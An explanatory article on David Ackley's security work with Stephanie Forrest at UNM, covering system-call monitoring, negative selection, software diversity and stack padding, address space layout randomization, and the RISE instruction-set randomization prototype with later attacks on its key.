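# David Ackley's work with Stephanie Forrest on computer immunology

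## What was computer immunology, and which papers did David Ackley write?

Computer immunology is an approach to computer security that takes its methods from animal immune systems. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist who came to the University of New Mexico (UNM) in 1990, developed it there with her students and colleagues. David Ackley, who taught in the same department, had worked on neural networks and on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and machines. He and Forrest worked together on security from about 1995 to 2006. The papers he co-wrote in the programme mostly concern another idea borrowed from biology, deliberately making computers different from one another. He did not co-write the papers that introduced the programme's founding detection methods.

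Forrest started from the way the immune system handles information. In *The Biology of Computer Security*, a 2005 magazine article from the University of New Mexico, she recalled being interested in the immune system "as a computational device" that detects an infection, selects a response and turns the response off at the right time, all in a way quite unlike an ordinary computer.

### Self and nonself

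Immunologists have traditionally described the immune system's task as telling "self", the body's own cells and molecules, from "nonself", foreign material such as bacteria, viruses and parasites, and eliminating the nonself. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) applied this description to computers. Self is whatever normally belongs to a protected system or happens in it. Nonself might be an unauthorised user, the foreign code of a virus or worm, unexpected code hidden in a seemingly useful program, or corrupted data. A computer immune system built on these principles would need a stable definition of self and ways to detect and remove intruders, remember past infections, recognise new ones, manage its own responses and protect itself from attack.

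Telling self from nonself is hard in both bodies and computers. In the body, both consist of the same building blocks, chiefly proteins. By the estimate the article cites, a vertebrate must be able to detect some 10^16 foreign patterns, yet it has only about 10^5 genes from which to build its immune system and everything else. The immune system sometimes makes mistakes, which cause autoimmune diseases. A computer's self keeps changing legitimately as people install programs and open accounts, and a networked machine has no boundary as clear as an animal's skin. Forrest and colleagues therefore did not expect perfect detection. They preferred a missed attack to a false positive, an alarm raised by harmless activity, because a second layer of defence may catch what the first misses.

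Applying the analogy depends on choosing what in a computer corresponds to the peptide, the short protein fragment by which immune cells recognise an intruder. The article lists many candidates, including network packets, patterns of memory access, the instructions in a stored program and a user's typing rhythm. Of the two methods it develops, system-call monitoring borrows little more than the general idea of a learned self, while negative selection copies a specific mechanism of the immune system. The article also notes that immune systems do not protect secrets, so the analogy is of little help with confidentiality and privacy, which make up a large part of computer security.

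### System-call monitoring

A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A program running normally makes these requests in recurring sequences, and an attacker who subverts the program is likely to disrupt them. The UNM group monitored programs that run with special privileges, because an intruder who controls one can gain control of the machine.

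The method first records a trace of system calls during normal operation. It slides a window of fixed length along the trace, one call at a time, and stores each distinct sequence in a database. Later it slides the same window along a new trace and counts the sequences missing from the database. The article's example has seven calls and a window of three. The normal trace runs open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap (mmap maps a file into memory). In the suspect trace, the sixth call is mmap instead of read.

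| Window | Normal trace | Suspect trace | Suspect sequence in database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, mmap | yes |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, mmap, open | yes |
| 4 | mmap, open, read | mmap, open, mmap | no |
| 5 | open, read, mmap | open, mmap, mmap | no |

The fifth window of the normal trace repeats the first, so the database holds four patterns. The suspect trace has 2 mismatches in 5 windows, or 40%. A single altered call in the middle of a longer trace would appear in three windows and could produce three mismatches.

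In the real experiments the window was six calls long, and the method ignored each call's parameters. Each program had its own database, which the authors compare to the way different tissues express different proteins. The group sent 112 artificial messages to sendmail, a program that delivers email, which produced 891 distinct sequences. The file-transfer server ftpd produced 663, and the printing program lpr produced 182. These small numbers matter because the method can work only if a program's normal behaviour is a small part of what it could do.

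A trial of lpr in everyday use gave messier results. The database grew from 171 sequences after one month to 354 after four, mostly because of network errors when the system was under load. The researchers had expected more growth. Still, each new sequence would have counted as a mismatch against the first month's database, even though nobody was attacking the system.

When the group compared one program's normal behaviour with another program's database, 40–80% of the sequences failed to match. During several common intrusions into the three programs, the mismatch rate was generally between 1% and 20% over the whole trace. An average over a whole trace understates a short burst of strange behaviour, and for one successful attack on sendmail the group also plotted the number of mismatches within the latest 20 calls, which shows where in the trace the disturbance occurred. The article gives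 no false-positive rate, so it is hard to say whether a mismatch rate of 1% would stand out in daily use. The group did the tracing and analysis off-line, on recorded behaviour. Forrest and colleagues called their results "quite preliminary" and wrote that a system built on these ideas needed a great deal more testing and development before deployment.

Forrest, Hofmeyr, Somayaji and Longstaff had first published the technique a year earlier, in "A sense of self for Unix processes". The 1997 article uses a slightly different version that gave better results. The 1996 paper received a Test of Time Award from the IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium in 2020, according to Forrest's CV at Arizona State University.

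### Negative selection

The second method imitates the training of T cells, one of the immune system's main kinds of detector cell. A partly random genetic process produces their receptors, so some new T cells bind to the body's own proteins. Immature T cells pass through the thymus, an organ where these proteins circulate, and those that bind to them die. The survivors enter the rest of the body, where anything they bind to is probably foreign. Only about 2% of the immature cells survive, though biologists did not know how much of the loss this censoring caused.

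Forrest had turned the mechanism into an algorithm in 1994, in "Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer", written with the immunologist Alan Perelson and two others. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, his introduction to a reprint of that paper, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The 1997 article sets the algorithm out in three steps:

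1. Generate detectors that fail to match self. The general way is to make strings at random, compare each with the self strings and throw away those that match.
2. Compare the detectors with the protected data as time goes on.
3. When a detector matches, conclude that the data have changed, and at which place.

Self here is a set of strings of equal length, such as the successive segments of a file, and each detector is a string of the same length. The group used the r-contiguous-bits rule, under which two strings match if they are identical at r or more consecutive positions. If a perfect match were required, each detector would be nearly useless because it could match only one foreign string.

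For example, with eight-bit strings and r = 4, self might consist of the single string 10110100. The random candidate 00110011 agrees with it at positions two to five, a run of four, so the procedure discards the candidate. The candidate 10010110 agrees with self at six of the eight positions, but the longest unbroken run is three, so it survives as a detector. If a virus then flips the third bit of the protected string, changing it to 10010100, the detector agrees with the altered string on the first six bits and raises the alarm.

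The use of bit strings to represent molecules came from theoretical immunology. Forrest and Beauchemin (2007) explain in *Computer immunology*, a later review with the same title as the 1997 article, that modellers use the similarity of two strings to represent how strongly the molecules bind, and treat them as bound if the similarity is above a threshold. This leaves out nearly all the physics of the real interaction, but it lets a computer simulate very many encounters quickly.

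When detectors are generated at random under the r-contiguous rule, the number of candidates to try often grows exponentially with the size of self, although faster algorithms exist for certain matching rules. The number of detectors needed is of the same order as the number of self strings, though Forrest and colleagues call this a gross simplification. In an early test on DOS, the operating system of many personal computers at the time, the group cut program files into 32-bit strings and infected them with various file viruses, with r set between 8 and 13. One self set of 655 strings needed as few as 10 detectors for essentially 100% reliability, probably because a virus disturbs many segments of a file and a single match is enough to reveal it. The test was also easy because program files seldom change. Efficient cryptographic methods for detecting changes already existed, and the group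 thought their algorithm was better suited to noisy or changing data.

In return, the work of negative selection is easy to divide among computers. Each detector covers a small part of nonself, so several computers can each run some of the detectors and together still cover most of nonself. A database of normal patterns can't be divided this way, because a machine with only half of it would flag the other half as intrusions. The group later used negative selection in LISYS, a prototype that monitored a local network for unusual connections.

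### The papers Ackley co-wrote

Stephanie Forrest, Steven Hofmeyr and Anil Somayaji wrote "Computer Immunology", which appeared in October 1997 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. David Ackley did not co-write that paper, the 1994 paper that introduced negative selection, the 1996 paper that introduced system-call monitoring, or *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (1997), in which Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest set out the group's design ideas.

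One passage of "Computer Immunology" does relate to Ackley's part of the programme. Each animal in a population has its own set of protective cells, so a disease that gets past one animal's defences won't necessarily get past another's. "Computer Immunology" proposes that each protected computer should likewise have its own detectors, "or even a unique version of software". Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) had written about unique versions of software five months earlier in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, which they presented in May 1997 at a workshop on operating systems. They proposed automatically introducing random differences between copies of a program, and tested one method, which pads the program's working memory by random amounts.

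Ackley and Forrest co-wrote three more security papers. *Computation in the Wild*, a chapter by Forrest, Balthrop and colleagues (2002) with Ackley as fourth author, describes networked computers as a kind of ecosystem and uses LISYS as an illustration. The manuscript is dated July 6, 2002. The chapter is often dated 2005, but according to Forrest's publication list (2017), it first appeared in a 2004 book and was reprinted in another in 2005. The other two papers concern RISE, a prototype that gives each running program its own secret encoding of machine instructions, so that an attacker's code does not run as intended. "Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks" (2003) is by Barrantes, Ackley, Forrest, Palmer, Stefanovic and Dai Zovi. The longer "Randomized instruction set emulation", by Barrantes, Ackley, Forrest and Stefanovic, appeared in a journal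 in 2005.

The publication lists show no fifth security paper by the pair. Forrest's page on security and immunology, *CyberBio*, lists the same four. So does dblp's *David H. Ackley*, his entry in an online index of computer science, though it omits Forrest's name from the 2003 paper, while her own lists include it. Her full list adds three papers on real immune systems, which she and Ackley wrote with Derek Smith and Alan Perelson. Two of these, from 1998 and 1999, examine how earlier infection or repeated yearly vaccination affects how well a vaccine works. The third, also from 1998, describes a way to simulate immune systems of realistic size. The pair thus applied computing to immunology as well as immunology to computing. They also shared two research grants for 2000–2005, from the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, totaling nearly two million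 dollars, with Forrest as principal investigator.

Elena S. Ackley, not David Ackley, co-wrote the group's papers on "negative databases", which store the complement of a set of records in order to hide the records themselves. The papers list her as E. S. Ackley, but the title page of *On-line Negative Databases* (Esponda, Ackley and colleagues, 2004) gives her full name. She and David Ackley have published together on other subjects.

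Ackley also wrote about security in a paper of his own, *Real artificial life* (Ackley, 2000), where he complained that millions of personal computers were joining the internet with "no immune system, and precious little sense of self". As an example of a remedy, he described ccr, a system he had begun in 1989 in which users' computers talk to each other directly. A ccr program limits how much data it will read from any other machine and how much work it will do for that machine. In a simulated flood of messages with the limits disabled, the receiving program grew past 200 megabytes and almost stopped working. With the usual limits in place, it stayed under 10 megabytes and kept its normal pace. This was one staged attack between two copies of his own software, but it shows a defence that needs no detector and no definition of nonself. In the acknowledgements, Ackley wrote that many of the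 paper's ideas had grown out of work with Forrest, and that only deadlines kept her from being a co-author.

On his UNM web page, Ackley writes that he and Forrest "found common ground applying biological principles to computer security" and worked on several projects with her students and others. He does not claim to have originated the ideas, and he describes the 2003 RISE paper as a report of the work of Elena Gabriela Barrantes, then Forrest's doctoral student, and several co-authors. He singles out the theme of diversity, which he remembers as a "difficult sell" at first. The group suggested changes to compilers, operating systems and finally machine instruction sets, where designers had long put efficiency above everything else. Every change reduced efficiency, at least in small ways.

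## How can making computers differ from one another protect them?

Manufacturers try to make every copy of a computer or program identical because identical machines behave consistently, run the same software and cost less to debug and maintain. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest and colleagues acknowledged these benefits but argued that uniformity also helps attackers. Anyone who finds a way into one computer can get into every other computer with the same configuration, so a script written against one machine is likely to work on thousands of others.

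If every machine needed its own attack, breaking into many of them would take far more work. The authors expected that only sites with valuable information would then be worth attacking, and that those sites could adopt stronger protection. Variation mainly protects the population of machines. A randomly varied program still contains its errors, and an attacker who studies that copy can exploit them, but its owner gains some safety from attacks developed for other copies.

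Besides the immune system, Forrest and her co-authors pointed to ecosystems, which become more vulnerable to fire, infestation and disease when a few species dominate. They also had a precedent from computing. After the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988, investigators observed that it could infect only a few types of machine. Forrest and her co-authors knew of no security system that had since adopted diversity as a defense.

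Software engineers already used diversity to make programs more reliable. Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003) explain in *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks* that engineers produce perhaps ten independent versions of a program, hoping that the versions will fail on different occasions. Security may need a different version for every copy of the program. That is too many to write by hand, so a machine has to generate the differences.

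### The box and the noise

Forrest and colleagues summed up their strategy in two maxims, "avoid unnecessary consistency" and "surround the box with noise". The box is the idealised computer that the rules of a programming language describe. The rules of C, for example, determine the result of a calculation, but not the memory address of a variable or the amount of empty space beside it. Compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions, usually handle these details the same way every time. An attack may depend on this consistency, even though a correct program does not.

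Ackley and Forrest wanted any property that a language leaves arbitrary to be random, rather than "unspecified but usually constant". Programs that rely only on what the language guarantees should then run as before, while attacks that rely on accidental regularities would probably fail. This works even if the defender does not know about a security hole in advance.

Four guidelines narrowed the search for useful variations:

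1. Preserve what the program does for its users, so that the same input gives the same output on every computer.
2. Put the variation where it will most disrupt known or expected methods of attack.
3. Minimise the loss of speed and the cost of creating and maintaining the differences.
4. Choose the differences at random, because methods that depend on understanding each varied property would probably not scale as well.

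Ackley and Forrest favoured late changes to keep costs down. They expected that altering a program as it loads into memory would be cheaper than compiling a separate copy, and that compiling would be cheaper than having developers write several versions.

Their proposals covered many parts of a system:

| What varies | Example | What it might disrupt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive code | Insert instructions that do nothing | Attacks that depend on exact timing | May interfere with compiler optimisations |
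| Code order | Shuffle blocks of code, or instructions within a block | Some viruses | May slow the program considerably |
| Memory layout | Add random gaps or move variables | Buffer overflows | Compatibility with existing libraries |
| Library routines and system calls | Change their names and the order of their arguments | Viruses and worms | Users must convert programs from elsewhere |
| System files | Give common files unusual names | Attacks that look for those files | Administrators need a secure way to translate the names |
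| Safety checks | Let each copy perform a few randomly chosen memory checks | Attacks that overrun memory | Each copy catches only some errors |

The authors did not expect every variation to be useful. Shuffling a program's blocks would probably not stop most file-infecting viruses, which attach themselves to the end of a program and insert one jump to their own code. For insecure network connections, the authors thought cryptography would help more than diversity. They considered memory layout a promising place to start because buffer overflows were an important route for intruders.

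### The stack-padding experiment

A buffer overflow is possible when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, a buffer, for input and fails to check that the input fits. Much of this memory is on the stack, where each running function has its own area, the stack frame. The frame also contains the return address, which is where the processor should continue when the function ends. Input that runs past the buffer can replace this address and send the processor to instructions the attacker has chosen. To do this reliably, the attacker must know how far the return address is from the start of the buffer and where the instructions are.

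Forrest and colleagues tried to make the distance unpredictable. They modified gcc, a compiler for C and other languages, to add a random multiple of 8 bytes, from 8 to 64, to every stack allocation larger than 16 bytes. They left smaller allocations alone because they believed an overflow attack needed a larger buffer, and they did not test other thresholds.

They tested the modified compiler on lpr, the printing program, under Linux. An attack posted to a security mailing list in October 1996 used an overlong command-line argument to make lpr open a command shell with full administrative rights. In the padded version of lpr, the argument no longer overwrote the return address, and the attack failed.

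To estimate the overhead, the authors examined gcc itself and gzip, a file compression program. In gzip, 17 of 125 stack slots were above the threshold, as were 313 of 6,183 in gcc. These slots made up 93% of gzip's stack use and 64.7% of gcc's. The padding averages 36 bytes per slot, so a typical compilation would add about 612 bytes to gzip's stack. The authors estimated that static stack space, the part fixed at compilation, would grow by 10–15%. They found negligible differences in processor time for the two programs, but thought tests on other programs might show some slowing.

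Eight equally likely paddings provide only 3 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 8), the same as three coin tosses. An attack built for one padding would fit about 125 of every 1,000 separately compiled copies. Because the padding stays the same once the program is compiled, an attacker who can keep trying against one copy needs at most eight attempts, and 4.5 on average.

Whole programs can differ in far more ways. Seventeen padded slots in gzip allow 8^17 combinations, or about 2 × 10^15. But an attack on one buffer depends only on the padding between that buffer and the return address. Even if there were two padded slots between them, with 15 possible totals, the most common total would still occur one time in eight.

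The test on lpr shows that a real attack depended on an accidental feature of the program's layout, and that a small change to a compiler could remove that feature. It is much weaker evidence that randomness helps, because the attack was written for an unpadded program and the modified compiler always added at least eight bytes to a large buffer. Adding the same eight bytes on every machine might also have stopped the attack. A better test would have adapted the attack to one padded copy and then tried it on many others, but the authors report no such trial.

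Padding also did not move the attacker's instructions. Linux kept the original command-line argument at a predictable address, and the attack sent the processor there. The authors suggested randomising such locations too.

### Objections

Attackers can allow for padding by building attacks that tolerate a range of layouts. Barrantes and colleagues, including Ackley and Forrest from the 1997 paper, acknowledged in their 2003 paper on RISE that attackers had already found ways to cope with differences between versions of a program. Random padding forces attackers to use such techniques and makes the attack code longer, in proportion to the range of the padding. In the lpr experiment, the smallest and largest paddings differed by only 56 bytes, so the extra burden would have been slight.

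The same paper describes StackGuard, a defence that places a hard-to-guess value in front of the return address and checks it before the function returns. An overflow that overwrites memory up to the return address will almost certainly change that value, even if the attacker has allowed for different layouts.

A more general objection is that diversity amounts to "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Forrest and colleagues agreed that this practice deserved its bad reputation in cryptography, where secret algorithms often turn out to have serious flaws once they become known. But they replied that all security ultimately depends on keeping something secret, such as a password or a private key. Randomisation adds secrets that a machine generates automatically and that correct programs never need. They also argued that randomisation removes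 some obscurity by eliminating hidden regularities that the designers never noticed and that an attacker might discover.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Publishing the modified compiler would not reveal the padding in any particular copy of a program, just as publishing an encryption algorithm does not reveal the keys. But like a key, the padding must stay hidden and have too many possible values to guess, and three bits allow only eight.

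Diversity also can't protect against mistakes in what a program is written to do. C leaves undefined what happens when a program writes past the end of a buffer, which is what a buffer overflow exploits, so variants can differ there. But if a programmer forgets to check whether a user may read a private file, every variant will hand over the file, because each one carries out the same faulty instructions. The authors acknowledged that many exploitable holes are of this kind.

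Finally, variation can break programs that people rely on. A program may contain a bug that does no harm as long as memory is arranged in the usual way, and random changes can expose it. Ackley and Forrest acknowledged that this could disrupt legitimate use and that diversity would complicate testing. They also thought that a program that survives random variation deserves more trust. That mostly benefits developers who test many variants before release. It helps users less if a working program suddenly crashes, and the developer might not be able to reproduce the fault on a different copy.

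Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, describe a possible way to reproduce faults. Each copy could include the random number the compiler used to create it, which would let the developers rebuild that exact variant.

### Cohen's earlier proposal

Fred Cohen, a computer security researcher, proposed automated diversity in 1993, four years before the UNM paper. In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, he blamed the success of attacks partly on "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack". His remedy was to automatically generate programs that did the same work with different code. According to Homescu and colleagues, he wanted to make attacks so complex that they would not be worth carrying out, even if they could eventually succeed.

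Homescu and his co-authors credit the 1997 paper with the first practical implementation of software diversity as a security defence that they know of. They add that it implemented or discussed several of Cohen's ideas. The paper does not cite him, so the overlap does not show that the UNM group took the ideas from him. The 2003 RISE paper does cite his work. Cohen (2003) recommended his old paper as "a more general approach" in *Preventing exploitation with rebasing*, a February post to a mailing-list discussion about moving code in memory.

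### Address space layout randomization

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places the main parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses. PaX, a project to make memory errors harder to exploit on Linux, introduced it in July 2001. In *20 Years of PaX*, PaX Team (2012) recalled that ASLR was meant as a "stopgap measure" and reported that it was by then widely used on Windows, Linux, iOS and BSD operating systems.

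ASLR differs from stack padding in where and when it introduces variation. PaX's design document describes three random shifts that the operating system chooses each time a program starts: one for the program and the memory next to it, one for shared libraries and similar material, and one for the stack. The distances inside each region stay the same. ASLR thus makes the attacker's instructions harder to find, the part of the lpr attack that padding had not addressed. It also fits the preference in the 1997 paper for making changes late, since one compiled program can have a different layout every time it runs.

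No clear evidence shows that the designers of ASLR drew on the UNM work. PaX's published overview calls ASLR "a form of diversification", but neither it nor the design document names Forrest, Ackley or Cohen. In *Phrack Prophile on The PaX Team* (TCLH, 2009), an interview in a hacker magazine, the project's developer describes its origins. The developer mentions an unsuccessful attempt to develop a security product for Windows and some reading about the memory hardware of Intel-compatible processors, but no academic research on diversity. Independent invention therefore seems likely, but it is not certain because the interview does not cover how ASLR itself began.

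Another operating system, OpenBSD, adopted a related idea at almost the same time. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, a website about its defences, Artur Grabowski added an optional random offset to the stack in August 2001. He wrote that it gave no "real security", but that "it raises the bar for script-kiddies and it's really cheap". The UNM paper makes much the same argument about low overhead.

ASLR gave attackers far more possibilities to search than the eight paddings. On 32-bit PCs, the PaX design used 16 random bits each for the program and the libraries, giving 65,536 possible positions for each, and 24 for the stack, giving about 16.8 million. If the layout changes before every attempt and the attacker must guess N bits, the chance of success within x attempts is 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x. With 16 bits, an attacker has about a 1.5% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Wrong guesses also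 tend to crash the program, which can alert its owner.

Some network servers keep the same layout from one connection to the next, so an attacker can rule out each wrong guess, which raises the chance of success to x/2^N. Homescu and colleagues report that an attack on 32-bit ASLR, using a computer from 2004, found the right position in 216 seconds. At a similar rate, an attacker would run through eight paddings in a fraction of a second. Computers with 64-bit addresses have room for much more randomness, as the teaching chapter *ASLR* points out.

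More randomness does not help if the attacker can read the secret. The PaX overview acknowledged that attacks needing particular addresses become fully reliable when another bug reveals those addresses. grsecurity's *KASLR*, a critique of address randomization in operating-system kernels, compares removing such leaks to a game of whack-a-mole, because operating systems also reveal addresses by design. Ordinary ASLR is especially vulnerable to leaks because it moves large regions as a whole, so one known address inside a library reveals the location of everything else in it.

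Attackers can use this to assemble an attack from short pieces of a program's own code, known as gadgets, without injecting any instructions. One defense is to vary the code inside each region. This made reordering blocks and instructions valuable, though it had no obvious use against most viruses in 1997. Homescu and colleagues built a compiler that made small changes at the level of individual instructions. It affected up to 99.99% of gadgets and slowed programs by about 5% on average. The 1997 authors had considered it expensive to compile a unique version of a program for every machine. Using cloud-computing prices from April 2013, Homescu and his co-authors calculated that a million different builds of Firefox would cost between $7,020 and $13,520, or about one cent each.

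Even these finer differences can fail if an attacker can examine memory while the program runs. In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2020), Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues studied attacks that start from one leaked address and follow the program's own jumps to find more code. They tested up to 20 applications, including six browsers. A single round of randomising individual instructions removed up to 90% of the available gadgets and defeated the search techniques of the time. They calculated that defences that keep rearranging a program as it runs would have to change its layout at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the application, to stay ahead of the attacker.

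## Can a secret instruction set stop injected code?

Stack padding and ASLR hide where things are in memory, but an attacker who finds the right place can still supply instructions that any PC processor can run. RISE gave each running program its own secret instruction set. As Barrantes and colleagues put it in their 2003 paper, it is "hard to get much done when you don't know the language", so an intruder's code would fail wherever it landed.

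Two teams published this idea at the same conference in October 2003. Ackley notes that the other team, at Columbia University, worked independently. Its paper, by Gaurav Kc, Angelos Keromytis and Vassilis Prevelakis, proposed a processor that would hold the secret key in a special register, whereas RISE worked entirely in software. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* (2017), a paper on the method, credits the Columbia team with the first proposal, but neither team has clear priority because both published at the same conference. Both dblp and the citation record on Ackley's page omit Forrest from the paper by Barrantes and colleagues, but its first page lists her third of six authors.

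### Scrambling and restoring the code

Manufacturers build a processor's instruction set into the hardware, so the UNM team could not change it directly. They ran each protected program inside an emulator, a piece of software that stands between the program and the processor. They chose Valgrind, a free tool for finding memory errors, because it already translated x86 instructions, the kind most PCs use, while a program ran. RISE adds these steps:

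1. When a program starts, RISE reads its code from the local disk, which the design treats as trustworthy.
2. RISE generates a secret random byte for each byte of code and combines the two by XOR. This operation compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.
3. The scrambled code stays in memory.
4. Just before an instruction runs, the emulator applies XOR with the same secret bytes, which restores the original instruction.

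Suppose the code contains the byte 90 and the secret byte is 3C, both in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits. In binary these are 10010000 and 00111100, and XOR gives 10101100, or AC. Applying XOR with 3C again turns AC back into 90. An attacker's code enters memory through the network while the program is running, so it misses the scrambling but still goes through the restoring step:

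| | Byte supplied | Byte in memory | Byte that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own code | 90 | AC | 90 |
| Injected code | 90 | 90 | AC |

On an x86 processor, 90 means "do nothing" and AC means "load a byte from memory", so the attacker's instruction has become one the attacker did not choose.

RISE uses a new key each time a program starts. To make the restoring step produce four particular bytes, an attacker has to guess among 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, compared with eight in the stack-padding experiment. RISE also doesn't depend on how the injected code got in, so it could stop attacks that use undiscovered flaws.

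The team scrambled programs as they loaded, in keeping with the group's earlier preference for late changes. This let the team protect existing programs without recompiling them or seeing their source code. But it worked only if RISE could distinguish code from data, and some programs mix the two. Some compilers, for example, put tables of addresses among the instructions. RISE scrambled these tables with the surrounding code, but the program read them as data, so they weren't unscrambled and the program jumped to a random address. The team had to add a check for such tables.

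Valgrind caused another problem by occasionally running a function that belonged to the protected program. The real processor then tried to execute scrambled instructions, and Valgrind crashed. The crashes irritated the researchers, but also showed that RISE immediately exposed code running on the wrong side of the boundary between Valgrind and the program.

Keeping the instruction set secret also took extra memory. Programs normally share one copy of common libraries, but RISE gave each program a private, scrambled copy. These copies and the keys each needed about as much space as the protected code.

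### What happens when random code runs

The byte AC in the example is a legal x86 instruction. The designers of x86 assigned meanings to so many byte patterns that random bytes often form valid instructions. A program under attack may therefore keep running for a while, doing things nobody intended.

To find out how long, Barrantes and colleagues wrote a small program containing attack code that would open a command shell with full administrative rights. They scrambled the code differently in each of 30,000 runs and then made the program jump into it.

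| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash from a bad memory address (segmentation fault) | 25,162 | 83.9% |
| Crash from an illegal instruction | 4,504 | 15.0% |
| Crash from another addressing or arithmetic error | 279 | 0.9% |
| Apparently endless loop | 55 | 0.2% |
| Shell opened | 0 | 0% |

Of the runs, 99.82% crashed, and more than a quarter stopped at the first byte of the attack code. None of the 30,000 runs opened a shell. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of that result would be only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower.

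The test, however, checked whether the attack achieved its purpose, and random code could do other damage before it crashes. The authors also warned that the test program was unusually small. In a larger program, more random addresses would be valid, so fewer runs would end in an address error and some might cause subtle harm.

Tests on three real servers partly supported the warning about address errors. Over 139 runs, illegal instructions caused 73% to 84% of the failures, depending on the server. The code still failed quickly, after an average of 2.8 to 4.1 instructions. As a rough guide, if every random instruction had the same chance of ending the run, an average of three instructions before failure would imply a one-in-four chance each time, and about one run in 18 would get through ten instructions (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

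*Randomized Instruction Set Emulation*, the longer paper of 2005 by Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues, presents mathematical models of how random code behaves on x86 and on the PowerPC, another family of processors. Random code is harder to model on x86, where instructions vary in length, some are undocumented, and a random jump can land in the middle of another instruction. The models came closer to the measured behaviour on the PowerPC, which has a more constrained instruction set.

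The 2003 paper suggested making random code safer by using a larger secret instruction set with many unused patterns. If RISE represented each original byte by two bytes, for example, only 256 of the 65,536 possible pairs would be legal. A random pair would have a 1 in 256 chance of being legal, and five random pairs in a row would all be legal about once in a trillion times. The prototype kept a one-to-one match between bytes because this didn't change each program's size or layout, which made scrambling at loading time simple.

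### Tests against real attacks

The 2003 tests used two artificial attacks and twelve real ones from CORE Impact, a security testing toolkit. The real attacks targeted widely used Linux server software, including the Apache web server, the Samba file server and sendmail. The team first confirmed that every attack worked against the unprotected program, then found that all 14 failed with RISE.

That result is weaker than it looks, because nine of the 14 attacks also failed under Valgrind without RISE. Attacks of this kind depend on fine details of memory, and emulation alone disrupted them. The scrambling clearly stopped only five, the two artificial attacks and three real ones. The researchers reported this and said they hoped to test attacks adapted to the emulator.

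By 2005 the emulator no longer interfered, and RISE stopped every attack in a larger set of 20 synthetic and 15 real ones. This is much better evidence that a secret instruction set defeats ordinary injected code, although the attackers had not designed their code with RISE in mind.

RISE slowed some programs much more than others. In the 2003 paper, programs ran only about 5% slower under RISE than under Valgrind alone, but Valgrind was already very slow. In the 2005 tests, Apache took 1.05 to 2.88 times as long under RISE as it did running normally, depending on the task, while a job in LaTeX, a typesetting program, took about 16 times as long. This is probably because a web server spends much of its time waiting for disks and networks, whereas typesetting keeps the processor busy. The authors hoped that a faster emulator would make RISE practical.

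### Attacks that RISE does not stop

Even when RISE works, the program under attack usually crashes. For a server, this is better than a takeover, but it still denies service to users. The underlying error remains, so an attacker can send the same input again after each restart.

RISE does not stop attacks that inject no machine code. In a "return-into-libc" attack, the intruder changes addresses in memory so that the program calls one of its own library functions with harmful arguments. RISE restores that function correctly because it is part of the trusted code. An attacker can also alter a password file or other important data. Nor is RISE designed to stop viruses written in a word processor's macro language. Barrantes and colleagues stated these limits in the 2003 paper and expected people to combine RISE with defences such as randomized addresses.

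### Can an attacker discover the key?

The 2003 authors believed that RISE was "highly resistant" to attackers trying to discover its key, because they expected an attacker to have to guess a whole working piece of code at once, and most attack code is at least dozens of bytes long. But they recognized that if a flaw let a single byte of code produce an effect visible from outside, an attacker could guess that byte, though the repeated crashes would alert an administrator.

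In *Where's the FEEB?* (2005), Sovarel, Evans and Paul tested this weakness at the University of Virginia. They recovered 100 bytes of a key, enough to infect a protected server with a worm, in just over six minutes on average. All 100 of their trials at that length succeeded. Recovering 4,096 bytes took about 49 minutes, with a 95% success rate.

The attack needed several favourable conditions:

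- The server had a flaw that let the attacker place code at a known memory address.
- The server kept using the same key while failed guesses crashed one process after another.
- The attacker could tell from a distance whether a guess had succeeded.
- The scrambling was simple enough for a known instruction and its scrambled form to reveal the key, as they do with XOR.

Sovarel and colleagues wrote a small server with a deliberate flaw and switched off address randomization. They also had to modify RISE, because the original prototype creates the key for a memory address only when code first runs there. Each new server process therefore had a different key for the area that received the injected code, and guesses against one process didn't help an attacker with the next. The 2003 paper had already suggested that there might be no keys for those addresses for an attacker to find. Sovarel and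 colleagues confirmed that unmodified RISE was "not vulnerable to our attack".

The result was more damaging to designs with short, repeating keys, such as the 32-bit XOR key in the Columbia prototype. Sovarel and colleagues concluded that such keys provide little security under realistic conditions. By 2005, RISE also offered a shorter repeating key as an option, although its default key was as long as the program. Sovarel and colleagues still considered instruction set randomization promising and suggested two repairs. A stronger cipher would stop known instructions from revealing the key, but decrypting every instruction might take too long. Choosing a new key after every crash would make earlier guesses useless, but an attacker could then force the whole server to restart by crashing one part of it.

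Barrantes supplied the RISE software for the tests, and Forrest commented on drafts. Barrantes then examined the prototype's weaknesses herself. In *Known/chosen key attacks against software instruction set randomization*, Weiss and Barrantes (2006) found that RISE worked against attackers who were unaware of it but that informed attackers could overcome it. They tested three kinds of attack, in which the intruder obtains a leaked key, influences the choice of key, or guesses enough of it to load further code. They also proposed solutions for a production version.

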